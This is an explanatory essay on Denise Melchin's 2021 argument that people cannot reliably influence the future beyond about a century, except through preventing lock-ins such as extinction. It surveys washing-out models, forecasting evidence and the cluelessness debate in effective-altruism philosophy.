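# Denise Melchin on whether we can predictably influence the far future

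## What Melchin claimed, and the exception she allowed

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They have long disagreed about how far ahead to look. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within the movement, describes it as a bet that, although future generations are harder to help than people alive today, there could be so many more of them that the numbers outweigh the difficulty. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that long-term effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, defines it in nearly the same way. The usual alternative is to fund work that brings benefits within years or decades,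 such as preventing malaria. People in the movement call this work "neartermist" or, more politely, "global health and wellbeing".

Denise Melchin, a member of the effective altruism movement, published *Why I am probably not a longtermist* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 September 2021. She listed her disagreements with longtermism and wrote under each what would change her mind. She warned that she had not investigated most of them thoroughly, hence the "probably" in the title. The post received 49 comments, and the forum's topic page *Criticism of longtermism and existential risk studies* lists it as further reading.

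Most of the post is about whether the long-term future is worth so much effort, and Melchin's argument about influencing that future does not depend on her answer. She gives less weight to creating happy people than to keeping people out of misery. She does not think humanity is especially good, citing genocide, hunger and factory farming, and she is unsure that the future will be better than the present. She also doubts that it will be very long, because she cannot see how the risk of extinction would fall and stay low.

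### The argument about influence

Melchin makes that argument in one short section near the end. She begins by saying she is "unconvinced that people can reliably have a positive impact" more than 100 years ahead, "maybe within a factor of 3", which gives a range of roughly 33 to 300 years. A few lines later she puts the limit at "several decades", and when she turns to what people might do about it, she asks about "the next few decades". The difference matters for an outcome that would become irreversible in 2150, about 130 years after she wrote, because that date is inside the widest reading of her horizon and far outside the narrowest.

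She allows one exception. People may be able to affect the far future if, within that same period, they can prevent or shape a "lock-in", by which she means "anything which humanity can never escape from". Her examples are extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Melchin does not explain why lock-in should be different, but a reason is easy to supply. An ordinary benefit lasts only until something undoes it. A later government can repeal a good law, and a well-run ministry can decline when its staff retire or its budget is cut. Later events cannot undo an irreversible outcome, so someone trying to prevent one needs to see only as far ahead as the event itself. To prevent an extinction in 2080, a person in 2021 would need to see 59 years ahead and know how to stop it, and the benefit would last as long as humanity survived.

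Melchin defines lock-in more strictly than later writers do. *What is lock-in*, a working definition written for the organisation Formation Research, describes lock-in risks as the probabilities that features of the world, typically harmful elements of human culture, become stable for long periods. A caste system that lasted a thousand years and then fell would count as a lock-in under that definition but not under Melchin's, because people eventually escaped it.

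Melchin cares only about lock-ins, or inescapable outcomes, that would be as bad as the current world or worse, "or maybe not much better". For example, she would not work to prevent a future where humans watch Netflix all day. She would find it disappointing, but still better than a world where people routinely starve to death. For the same reason, she avoids the term "existential risk" here. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition covers extinction and permanent collapse, but as she reads it, it also covers humanity's failure to reach a transhumanist future, where technology has carried people far beyond their present limits. Melchin considers that failure irrelevant.

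Extinction doesn't fit this test as well as she implies. She names it as an obvious lock-in but never says how an empty world compares with one in which many people go hungry. Someone who puts great value on creating happy people will rank the empty world far below the present one. Melchin confirmed in the comments that she puts some value on this, but she values it less than the longtermists around her do, and she says she is "not extremely concerned" about the potential that extinction would destroy. She does care very much about what extinction would do to the people alive at the time. That is a strong reason to prevent it, but a neartermist one, since it would apply just as well if humanity had only a century left.

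Melchin says she does not know enough about the probabilities of various bad lock-ins to judge whether they deserve to be the focus. If they turned out to be likely enough, she could imagine calling herself a longtermist "when pushed".

She gives no threshold for "likely enough", but other parts of the post suggest that a tiny probability would not qualify. Longtermists often reason from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people is worth as much as saving ten thousand people for certain. If the true chance is one in a hundred million, it is worth as much as saving only a hundred, and it is very hard to tell two such chances apart. Melchin is reluctant to act when the main argument is a calculation like this and the small probability is itself uncertain. She says her own record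 with such estimates is very poor, as the value they predicted did not materialise.

Melchin concludes that if nobody can avoid or shape a bad lock-in within the next few decades, "traditional neartermist" work is the best way to improve the world. She describes her views on this as very similar to those of Alexander Berger, who had worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell and defended the case for global health and wellbeing on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

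Melchin applies this reasoning to improving institutional decision-making, a field longtermists favour that aims to help governments and other large bodies choose better. She does not find it compelling, except where it could help soon enough to prevent or shape a lock-in. Her argument is consistent with the possibility that better decisions in a health ministry might do a great deal of good for 30 years. But on her view, supporters may not also count several thousand years of further benefit, so the field should be compared with malaria prevention on what it achieves in those 30 years.

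Commenters found a gap in this last step. One asked why someone who doubts influence beyond a century should go straight to malaria nets, when there might be room for a "medium-termist" who works on climate change. The objection is a good one by Melchin's own figures, because a horizon of 100 years, let alone 300, is much longer than most global health work takes to produce its benefits, and her premises do not determine which projects do best over that span. Another commenter argued that a person who does not know how to influence the future could invest money until a lock-in comes into view, or pay for research into the problem. The commenter wrote that if a large asteroid were on its way and nobody was sure how to stop it, the right response would be to put resources into finding out. This argument is weaker against Melchin than it seems, because the asteroid in the example is known to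 be coming, and she says she does not know the probability of such an event.

She expected to look into that probability "soon", but does not appear to have published a verdict. The closest she came is a list of links she added under the post. It includes an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, "Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk", which the EA Forum's *Existential risk* page dates to 6 April 2022, so she was still collecting material more than six months later. In the list she strongly supports arguing for existential risk reduction on empirical rather than philosophical grounds, but she gives no estimate of her own. Some later comments on Melchin's Forum profile concern dangers from AI, which many longtermists regard as the most likely source of a lock-in. In one, she replies to a writer who wanted a vast effort to make AI safe, asking in effect what she and half of all the graduates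 in the writer's city should concretely do now if they were convinced. The question resembles her doubts of 2021, though she does not mention lock-in.

### What she did not say

Melchin doubts that people can *reliably* have a *positive* impact more than a century from now. She does not claim that our actions have no effects after that point, which would be hard to defend. A couple who have a child in 2021 may well change who is alive in 2400, but an effect can be enormous and permanent without anyone having been able to direct it. Her wording suggests that she has yet to see good evidence of reliable positive influence, and she does not say that it is impossible.

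The word "never" in Melchin's definition of lock-in makes her exception narrower than it may first appear. Suppose a nuclear war kills a billion people and sets industry back by 150 years, after which civilisation recovers. This would be among the worst things that could happen by ordinary standards, but it falls outside her exception because humanity escapes from it. She would still have every reason to want to prevent it, for the sake of the billion people and of those who grow up in the ruins, and she says at the outset that causes commonly associated with longtermism may be important on other grounds. But she could not justify preventing it by the effects in the year 5000.

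Melchin writes that she cares about people's wellbeing "regardless of when it happens" and very much wants to hand the world on in a good state. Her one reservation is that this holds only if future people are as morally deserving as people today, but she does not count distance in time against anyone. An online bibliography's AI-generated abstract of her post wrongly describes her as unconcerned with far-future generations. This confuses a claim about what people can do with a claim about whom they should care for. Melchin asks to see a proven method of helping future people, which would not sway someone who thought those people counted for less.

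### The cases from history

Melchin asked for any example of "intentional impacts for more than a few hundred years out". She already knew some writing on the subject by Carl Shulman, a researcher in the movement. Two commenters on her post offered lists.

One list began with religious institutions, which Jewish and Christian leaders built to preserve their members' faith and keep peace between them. The commenter thought these leaders had been "somewhere between very and incredibly successful". The commenter also cited Judaism in the period of the Temple, which kept a fairly stable system going for several centuries and rebuilt the Temple after its destruction; Chinese dynasties and several European monarchies that planned for centuries ahead; and, on a slightly shorter timescale, the United States government, which other countries had imitated. The second list included the wheel, gunpowder,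 electricity, the US constitution, the Bible, the Quran, the Buddhist Pali canon, utilitarianism and the works of Shakespeare.

Several of these examples do not meet the request. The US constitution dates from 1787 and was 234 years old when Melchin wrote, so it had not yet reached the upper end of her range. Whoever made the first wheel presumably wanted to move something heavy, and Shakespeare wrote to fill a theatre. Somebody else would probably have made the inventions before long, so their inventors mostly affected only when they appeared. The dynasties did plan ahead, but for the survival of a ruling house, and it is far from obvious that their subjects were better off for it.

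Religions are by far the best examples. They have lasted for well over a thousand years, and their early leaders meant them to endure. A commenter, whom the next reply addresses as Khorton, objected that everyone affects the long-term future through the children they have and the lives they save, but doubted that anyone can decide *how* to affect it. The Bible has had a massive influence on world history, not all of it good, and the apostle Paul could not have guessed what his writings would do even a couple of hundred years after his death. Paul meets the request in one sense, because he wanted Christianity to spread and it did, but he did not plan many of the consequences that a historian would list today.

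The second commenter conceded that nobody can control such outcomes, but defended the weaker claim that people can steer by stages, much as a chess player who cannot calculate to the end of the game can still tell a stronger position from a weaker one. The commenter credited the idea to a lecture by Bostrom, who proposed technology, collaboration and wisdom as the signs of a stronger position. Someone replied that this sounded much like judging one's work by progress against malaria. The comparison is fair up to a point, since steering by stages also involves work with visible near-term results. But the claim about the far future depends on whether the chosen signs go with a better outcome centuries later, and we have no record of civilisations to check them against, as chess players have with millions of finished games.

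A larger problem with both lists is that nobody had counted the plans that failed. The first commenter saw this, and wrote that the successes were "obviously a minority". Suppose 1,000 founders set up institutions to last for centuries, 20 of the institutions lasted, and 10 of those did roughly the good their founders had in mind. A new founder with nothing else to go on should then expect a 1% chance of the same success. If only 40 founders had tried, with the same 20 institutions lasting and the same 10 doing good, the chance would be 25%, but the list of long-lived institutions would be identical.

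The lists show that people have sometimes set out to make something last for many centuries and succeeded, which gives Melchin a few of the examples she asked for. But her premise is about what people can do *reliably*, and examples picked because they lasted cannot establish a rate of success. A low rate would not settle the dispute by itself, because a longtermist can answer that long odds are acceptable when the benefit lasts long enough. A 1% chance of 500 years of some benefit has the same expected value as five years of it for certain, provided the failed attempts do no harm. A good neartermist project might match that. Better evidence would start from a complete list, such as every constitution adopted or every religious order founded in a given century, and record how long each one kept doing what its founders intended.

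## How quickly predictable effects fade

Without a record of that kind, writers on longtermism have relied mostly on models to estimate how quickly the effects someone could predict when choosing an action shrink over time. If they shrink fast enough, the distant future stops mattering to the choice, however many people will live in it. Longtermists and their critics call this "washing out". Melchin does not use the term, but it is the closest idea in the literature to her premise about influence. The idea is much older than longtermism. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody choosing rationally would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most", and Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quotes the passage as a concise statement of the problem.

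### Three ways to shrink a distant benefit

People who add up benefits over centuries may count later ones for less for several reasons. One is pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later. Another is the risk that civilisation will end and nobody will be around to benefit. A third is washing out, where the people exist and count in full, but the action's predictable effect on them has dwindled, perhaps because a later government reversed it or somebody else would have done the same thing by then. A 1% yearly discount, a 1% yearly chance of civilisation ending, or a 1% yearly loss of the remaining effect would each reduce the expected value of a benefit 100 years away to about 37% of the value of the same benefit today.

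A benefit of 1 unit a year forever adds up to about 100 units under any one of these discounts, and to about 33 under all three together. But only washing out matches Melchin's premise. She rejects pure time preference, and she could be certain that humanity would last a billion years and still think that nobody today can reliably improve life in the year 5000.

Suppose, for illustration, that an action predictably yields 1 unit of benefit a year at first, and that this rate halves every 100 years. The total never exceeds 100 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 144 units, however long the future lasts. Half of that arrives in the first century and 99.9% within a thousand years, so another billion years of civilisation would add almost nothing. With a half-life of 33 years the limit is about 48 units, and with 300 years it is about 433.

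Those half-lives are the two ends of Melchin's range, but she gives a horizon, not a half-life. Taken literally, a horizon of 100 years would allow 100 units and then nothing. The illustration also assumes that the effect keeps fading at the same proportional rate, which is the assumption most in need of evidence. If the fading slows down, effects in the distant future can add up to a great deal.

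### Webb's model of noisy forecasts

In 2021 Duncan Webb proposed a model in which the fading comes from errors in forecasting. An altruist who cares equally about all times has to choose between two projects that cost the same. The altruist estimates how much good each project will do in each future year. Webb calls this estimate a signal, and it equals the true benefit plus a random error. The errors average zero, but they tend to be larger the further ahead the altruist looks.

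Before making any estimates, the altruist expects a project to make no net difference in any given year and thinks good and bad effects are equally likely. The altruist combines this starting belief with the signal, giving noisier signals less weight. Let σ² be the variance of the starting belief, which measures how widely the true benefit might range, and let f(t) be the variance of the error t years ahead. The signal's weight is 1 / (1 + f(t)/σ²). When the two variances are equal, an estimated benefit of 100 counts as 50. When the error variance is nine times the starting variance, the same estimate counts as 10.

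The value of a benefit that seems likely to last forever therefore depends on the shape of f(t). If the noise grows in proportion to time, or more slowly, the total value has no upper limit. If the noise grows faster, for instance with the square of time, the weights fall so quickly that the total is finite, and a good enough short-term project can be worth more.

In *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, David Rhys Bernard tried to measure how fast the noise grows. He used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers in Colombia, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. The trials had followed people for between 5 and 20 years. Using separate data, Bernard fitted a statistical model linking early outcomes to later ones. He then used it to predict each trial's long-run effect from its early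 results, and compared the prediction with the effect the trial later found. Long-range questions may be easier or harder than short-range ones, so he compared predictions of the same result from different amounts of early data. For example, he could predict the 10-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data, and again from six.

The noise grew roughly in proportion to time. Bernard extended this trend far beyond his 20 years of data. In his summary, the weight on the signal falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168 years, but in his introduction the figures are 1,600 and 18,000 years. He calls both sets his preferred, best-case estimates.

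The discrepancy is large enough to reverse a decision. In an example from Webb, a programme that hands out bed nets seems likely to produce 100 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year for 70 years, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A longtermist project seems likely to produce 50 a year from year 200 to year 1,000. At face value, the longtermist project is better, with 40,000 QALYs to the bed nets' 7,000. It is slightly worse with the weights from Bernard's summary (about 4,400 to 4,700), but better with the weights from his introduction (about 10,100 to 5,900).

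If noise grows in proportion to time, an everlasting benefit has unlimited value, but the total builds up extremely slowly. With the weights from Bernard's summary, 1 unit a year for a billion years is worth only about 1,030 units. Bernard stresses that his estimates for Rethink Priorities are very uncertain and depend heavily on his modelling choices. Whether the noise grows slightly faster or slightly slower than in proportion to time also can't be determined from twenty years of data, and in Webb's model the total is finite if the noise grows faster and infinite if it grows slower.

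### What the forecasting record covers

Bernard's trials are unusual because they test predictions of what an intervention will change, which is the kind of prediction Melchin's premise is about. Most forecasting research tests predictions of what will happen. A demographer might predict a country's population in 2060 quite accurately but have no idea how a new school-building programme would alter it. To score a prediction about the programme's effect, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it, which is hard to establish without a control group.

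Even for prediction alone, the record is short. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested six statistical models on 10 economic variables from up to 18 countries. In a passage that the blogger himaginary (2026) reproduces, they concluded that well-calibrated forecasts are possible up to 25 years ahead but not 50. Calibration is a modest standard, because a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time is well calibrated even if the ranges are too wide to be of much use.

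Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for lessons in old forecasts made at least 10 years ahead. He learned little, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead. There is therefore hardly any direct evidence for or against Melchin about the period where her doubt begins.

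Bernard and Eva Vivalt address the question in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter of the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay written in response, they argue that forecasting over decades or centuries is made difficult by incomplete data and by nonlinear dynamics, in which small differences can grow into large ones. Researchers can collect more data without waiting decades. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, a researcher planned to show people with excellent forecasting records only a trial's early results, typically from year 2, and ask them to predict the later ones. If the later results come from year 10, this approximates an eight-year forecast without the wait.

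### Tarsney's model of lasting states

Webb admitted that his model poorly fits states that the world tends to stay in once it has entered them. Uncertainty about these is greatest at the start, when nobody knows which state the world will end up in, and falls afterwards. Extinction is the extreme case, because anyone who knew that humanity had died out in 2100 could easily predict the human population of 2900. Melchin's exception is for such states, so Webb's results bear on her rule but provide little evidence about the exception.

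Tarsney models such states directly. He imagines someone with $1 million to give away. The money would yield about 10,000 QALYs if spent on public health in poor countries, at about $3,000 per life saved and 30 QALYs per life. The alternative is research into pandemics that could end civilisation. Tarsney ignores anything this research might achieve in the next thousand years and asks what it would be worth after that.

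The research helps only if civilisation survives those thousand years because of it. Tarsney puts the chance of that at 2 in 100 trillion. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, then works out what share of that labour $1 million would buy. He thinks the result is almost certainly far too low, but he deliberately uses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

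Later events can cancel the benefit in two ways. Civilisation may perish anyway, or a new one might have replaced it if it had perished earlier. In both cases the world ends up as it would have been without the grant. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt). The rate r is a kind of hazard rate and works like a discount rate, even though the model doesn't give less weight to later people.

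In Tarsney's "steady state" future, people stay on Earth and live 6 billion QALYs a year for up to 500 million years. Multiplying this yearly figure by the chance that the research grant matters gives 0.00012 expected QALYs a year. The research beats the health grant only if r is below about 0.000000012, which means less than one cancelling event every 83 million years. Even if no cancelling event happened, the research would be worth only six times as much as the health grant.

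In his space-expansion scenario, people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, but more slowly once they have filled the Milky Way. The break-even rate in this scenario is about 0.000135 cancelling events a year, or one every 7,400 years. As the rate r falls below that, the value rises steeply, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. Over some ranges, cutting r by a factor of ten multiplies the value by about 10,000.

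| Average time between cancelling events | Research compared with health grant, steady future | Research compared with health grant, expanding future |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 times | 0.00034 times |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 times | 3.3 times |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 times | 33,000 times |
| 1 million years | 0.012 times | 47 million times |

The break-even rate also depends heavily on other inputs. If the grant has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference, and the Solar System eventually supports 100 times as much value as Earth does now, the break-even rate in the steady future rises to about 0.006 a year, or one event every 167 years. Tarsney thinks even a civilisation confined to one planet could realistically stay below that rate.

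Tarsney does not claim to know r, and he argues against using a single best guess. Suppose someone gives the expanding future a probability of 1 in 1,000 and, within it, gives another 1 in 1,000 to cancelling events being as rare as one in a million years. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant, even with pessimistic assumptions everywhere else. So the case for longtermism holds if people should always maximise expected value. But in this example it depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, and also on a 2-in-100-trillion chance that the research matters at all. Someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore such chances could still choose public health, so Tarsney's conclusion is mixed.

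The size of these probabilities is open to dispute. Tarsney thinks that if people settle space, there is at least a one-in-a-million chance of a civilisation that uses the energy of whole stars to run simulated minds. A reviewer suggested that the figure might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney calls that overconfident, but concedes that the evidence does not settle the matter. He thinks that on more optimistic assumptions, a person might have to ignore chances as large as 1 in 100 million before preferring the health grant.

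Melchin would probably not find this persuasive, because she is reluctant to act on small and uncertain probabilities, and such a grant has only a 2-in-100-trillion chance of mattering. But Tarsney does support her distinction between lasting states and everything else. He expects cancelling events to be more frequent for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. Melchin's doubts about improving institutional decision-making rest on similar reasoning.

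### Thorstad's few exceptions

David Thorstad argued for a similar position in *The scope of longtermism* (2021), three months before Melchin's post. He asks how often the best option is one whose expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of any alternative. He thinks this is true of some decisions, but of far fewer than many longtermists suppose.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that large long-term effects are usually very improbable. In the current version of the paper, he draws on research into how long historical shocks last. Economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. These comparisons are better evidence than the lists under Melchin's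 post, because they include places where the effects faded. But they cover only some economic and demographic effects, and Thorstad points out that the atomic bombs also ended a major war. Economists have found a few effects that may have persisted, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest. Thorstad replies that many such findings are controversial, and that the short-term effects were usually comparably important.

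He also argues that possible long-term benefits and harms often largely cancel out when people know little about either. Confusingly, he reserves the term "washing out" for this cancellation. His last reason is that people can only choose options they know about. There may be 17 children whose treatment for blindness, on the right days, would greatly improve the course of history. But a donor with $5,000 can't find them, and is choosing between half a dozen charities.

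Thorstad's main exception is the Space Guard Survey, which found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across for $70 million. Extinction lasts, astronomers can predict orbits well, and Congress had a workable plan to consider. Thorstad assumes that an asteroid this size hits Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10 trillion people are still to come. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected life saved, but his assumptions imply roughly $42,000, or about 1,700 lives for $70 million. He seems to have left out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. The best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so the survey is more cost-effective only if the future population is larger than he assumes. He cites estimates as high as 10^55.

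Like Melchin, Thorstad has a general rule against relying on far-future benefits, and both treat preventing extinction as the clearest exception. He is stricter about the exception, requiring good evidence about the risk as well as a lasting outcome, and he doubts that work on engineered pandemics or dangerous AI meets that standard. His general rule is weaker than hers, though, because he can accept that a vaccination campaign will do a little predictable good in the year 2400, as long as it does much more in the next few decades.

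## Whether we can tell good long-run effects from bad

An action may have large effects for thousands of years without anyone being able to judge whether its total effects are good or bad on balance. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It differs from washing out, where an action's predictable effects shrink to almost nothing. A person can safely ignore effects that small, but needs a reason to ignore unknown effects that might be enormous. Melchin's doubt that anyone can "reliably" do good a century ahead is compatible with either problem.

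### Symmetric and conflicting reasons

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, which holds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the decision to help. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so Greaves rejects the idea that distant effects die away like ripples on a pond.

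The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose each one independently has an equal chance of adding or subtracting 1 unit of value. After 10,000 effects, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and after a million, about 800. If helping the old lady is worth 1 unit, the unknown effects almost certainly matter more, and the chance that helping does more good than harm overall is close to 50%.

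Greaves argues that this is no reason to hesitate. Helping the old lady and walking past are equally likely to lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, so that possibility doesn't affect the difference in expected value between them. We can therefore decide based on the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls such cases "simple" cluelessness.

Greaves's solution relies on a principle of indifference: people should give two possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to expect one than the other. Applied without limits, the principle contradicts itself. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half, by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or one tenth, by listing ten colours. Greaves thinks the principle is still safe to use when the reasons for expecting each possibility match exactly, though she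 admits that nobody has worked out precisely how to restrict it. A later paper, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between "simple" and complex cases fails and that even the simple ones remain a problem.

Cluelessness is "complex" when there are reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would be much better than another's, different reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. Charity evaluators mostly count the child deaths that the nets prevent. But a child who lives another 60 years adds one person to the population for that time and may have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have. Some people think the world has too many people and others think it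 has too few, and their arguments aren't symmetrical. Foreign-funded health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own.

Suppose the nets give one child 60 extra years of life, and the effects on everyone else are worth anything from minus 200 to plus 200 such years. The total is then between minus 140 and plus 260. In the case of the old lady, symmetry was a reason to treat the unknown effects as zero. Here, zero is no better supported than minus 70, which would make the donation harmful.

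One way to represent this is with a set of probability estimates that all fit the evidence, instead of a single best guess. The donation does more good than keeping the money according to some estimates, and less according to others. Under the most permissive rule Greaves considers, people may do anything unless some alternative is better according to every estimate in the set. This rule permits giving to AMF, but it also permits a great many other things.

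Greaves herself is unsure how serious the problem is. She points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, but most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The donor in Greaves's example at least knows what the arguments are about. Jim Buhler describes a harder case in *Discussions of Longtermism should focus on the problem of Unawareness*, which he posted on 20 October 2025 for the Effective Altruism Forum's *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition*. A longtermist called Lola is thinking of donating to a campaign for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even if she could predict its effect on the climate, most of its long-run value would depend on other things, such as wars over resources and which technologies become entrenched. Some of the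 most important may be things nobody has thought of. Buhler uses the term "determinative unawareness" for cases where possibilities that the person deciding is unaware of determine whether an action is good overall.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill had already offered two replies. One is that everybody reasons with simplified models, and a missing possibility is much like any other missing information. Knowing it might have changed the decision, but people can still act rationally on what they know. The other is to add a catch-all category for everything we haven't thought of, and give it a probability and a value like any other outcome.

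Buhler answers that nobody knows what value to give the catch-all, which covers the outcomes we haven't thought of. Suppose Lola gives the outcomes she can think of a combined probability of 80% and an average value of plus 10, adding 8 to the expected value. The catch-all gets the other 20%. If its average value is below minus 40, the donation is harmful in expectation, and she has no good way to tell whether the value is that low. She can't assume it is zero, because she has evidence on both sides. New technologies have often had unforeseen harms, which suggests a negative value. But people may notice objections to acting more readily than objections to doing nothing, in which case the considerations she has missed would tend to favour acting.

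Lola might try to learn from how similar decisions turned out in the past. Buhler discusses the example of an altruist in 1800 who promotes peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection. Those look like good choices today, but nobody has seen their effects over a million years, which are the effects a longtermist cares about most. He concedes that he has not shown such evidence to be impossible, but argues that it is up to longtermists to find some.

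This seems a fair reply to the catch-all proposal, but it is much weaker over Melchin's timescale. Historians have many centuries of plans to study, and that record might give a rough idea of how often unforeseen effects reverse a plan's value within a hundred years. There is no such record for a million years. The argument therefore supports more doubt about more distant effects, but gives no particular reason to draw the line at 100 years.

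Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the argument at greater length. He argues that the evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to show which of two actions does more good, according to *CFP*, the Effective Altruism Forum's call for papers for a 2026 competition to criticise his work. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, reported that the competition received 76 entries. The three judges did not award a special prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that DiGiovanni's argument is sound, since he was one of the judges.

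Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that some actions can be ruled out even if the probabilities are vague. In an example where only two estimates fit the evidence, option A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, option B is worth 0 and 10, and option C is worth 4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both estimates, but tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 on both, so nobody should choose C. Jesse Clifton, another judge, liked the argument but doubted its practical importance. An option can be best on one estimate and terrible on another, and Clifton did not think being best on one was enough to outweigh other moral views.

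### A billion years and a hundred

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws on both kinds of doubt in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025). He argues that nobody can be justified in expecting to have more than a negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. In a 2023 draft, he explains that he uses "washout" more broadly than other writers do, to include cluelessness.

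His "infinite" argument starts from the possibility that the universe lasts forever and that each action has infinitely many good and bad effects. The total value of any action is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so giving a million dollars to charity can't be compared with burning down a neighbour's house. Even a 0.1% chance of such a universe makes the expected value undefined. This is a problem for people who add up all consequences without any cut-off, which Melchin does not do.

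In his cluelessness argument, Schwitzgebel tells stories in which apparent disasters are good for the distant future. In one, humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years and badly damage the planet. A year of Earth with people is worth 1 unit, a year of a healthy Earth without them 0.01, and a year of a damaged Earth 0.005. Over a billion years, a peaceful human extinction today is worth about 10 million units, mostly to animals such as dolphins, compared with about 5 million if humanity carries on.

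The result is fragile, because on the same figures a 1% chance that humanity survives the whole billion years raises the value of carrying on to about 15 million units, making it the better choice. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that a more peaceful intelligent species might evolve if humans went extinct. He does not recommend extinction, but claims that stories like this are about as plausible as the longtermists' and that nobody has a good way to choose between them.

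The negligibility argument is the closest to Melchin's. A donation today can make a difference in a billion years only if a chain of events stays unbroken for all that time. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it survives is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. Over Melchin's range, though, the same assumption gives the chain a 50% chance of surviving 100 years and a 12.5% chance of surviving 300.

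Schwitzgebel's conclusion does not depend on the 50% figure either. It holds for almost any constant rate, while Melchin's depends entirely on the rate. If the chance of a break were only 1% per century, the chain would have a 97% chance of lasting 300 years but still almost no chance of lasting a billion. Schwitzgebel also disagrees with her about the next few centuries. He thinks dangers from AI and climate change deserve attention partly for their effects in 600 years, and would place the cut-off somewhere between a thousand and a billion years.

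He is more sceptical than Melchin about extinction, which she treats as an obvious case where people might affect the far future. If he is right, nobody knows whether preventing extinction would have good effects a billion years from now, so she can't count those effects. But he thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over a thousand years, and points out that dolphins' descendants will not be building civilisations by then. Melchin could therefore keep extinction as an exception over a thousand years, which is far longer than her usual horizon. He also concedes that if someone could obliterate the Earth, it would be reasonable to expect a worse future even in a billion years.

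### From doubt to malaria nets

Even if Melchin is right to doubt long-run influence, neartermist work is not necessarily best. The commenter on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* who recommended research or saving also suggested building up the movement so that it would be ready when a lock-in approached. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reject nearly the same inference as Melchin's. They argue that some long-run effects are predictable. Even if no longtermist project looked better than the best short-term one today, they would still consider paying for research into long-run effects, or setting up a fund to spend when a good opportunity arose.

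Cluelessness affects these options too. Research and money held in a fund do good only if later people use them well. As Buhler points out, someone who can't tell whether humanity's survival would be good overall has no obvious reason to make future generations more capable. But Melchin's doubt is much milder. She says she does not know how likely the various lock-ins are and that the answer could change her mind, so she has good reason to value research into that question. Whether a donor's next $5,000 should go to that research or to bed nets depends on how much we are likely to learn from the research, which she does not discuss.

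Cluelessness is as much a problem for malaria charities as for longtermist projects, as Greaves's example shows. If the unknown effects of a donation to AMF could outweigh the known ones, a person who cares about total consequences can't say that donating is better than funding a longtermist project, or even than keeping the money. The permissive rule would allow Melchin to donate, but it doesn't support her claim that neartermist work is best.

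Melchin's best answer is probably that she knows nets prevent malaria and doesn't know what they will do to the world in 500 years, so she should decide based on what she knows. She can't defend this by counting later people for less, because she cares about people's wellbeing whenever it happens. She also can't say that the unknown effects average out to zero, because the arguments about population are not symmetric. She needs a principle of what philosophers call "bracketing", which lets people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and act on the rest.

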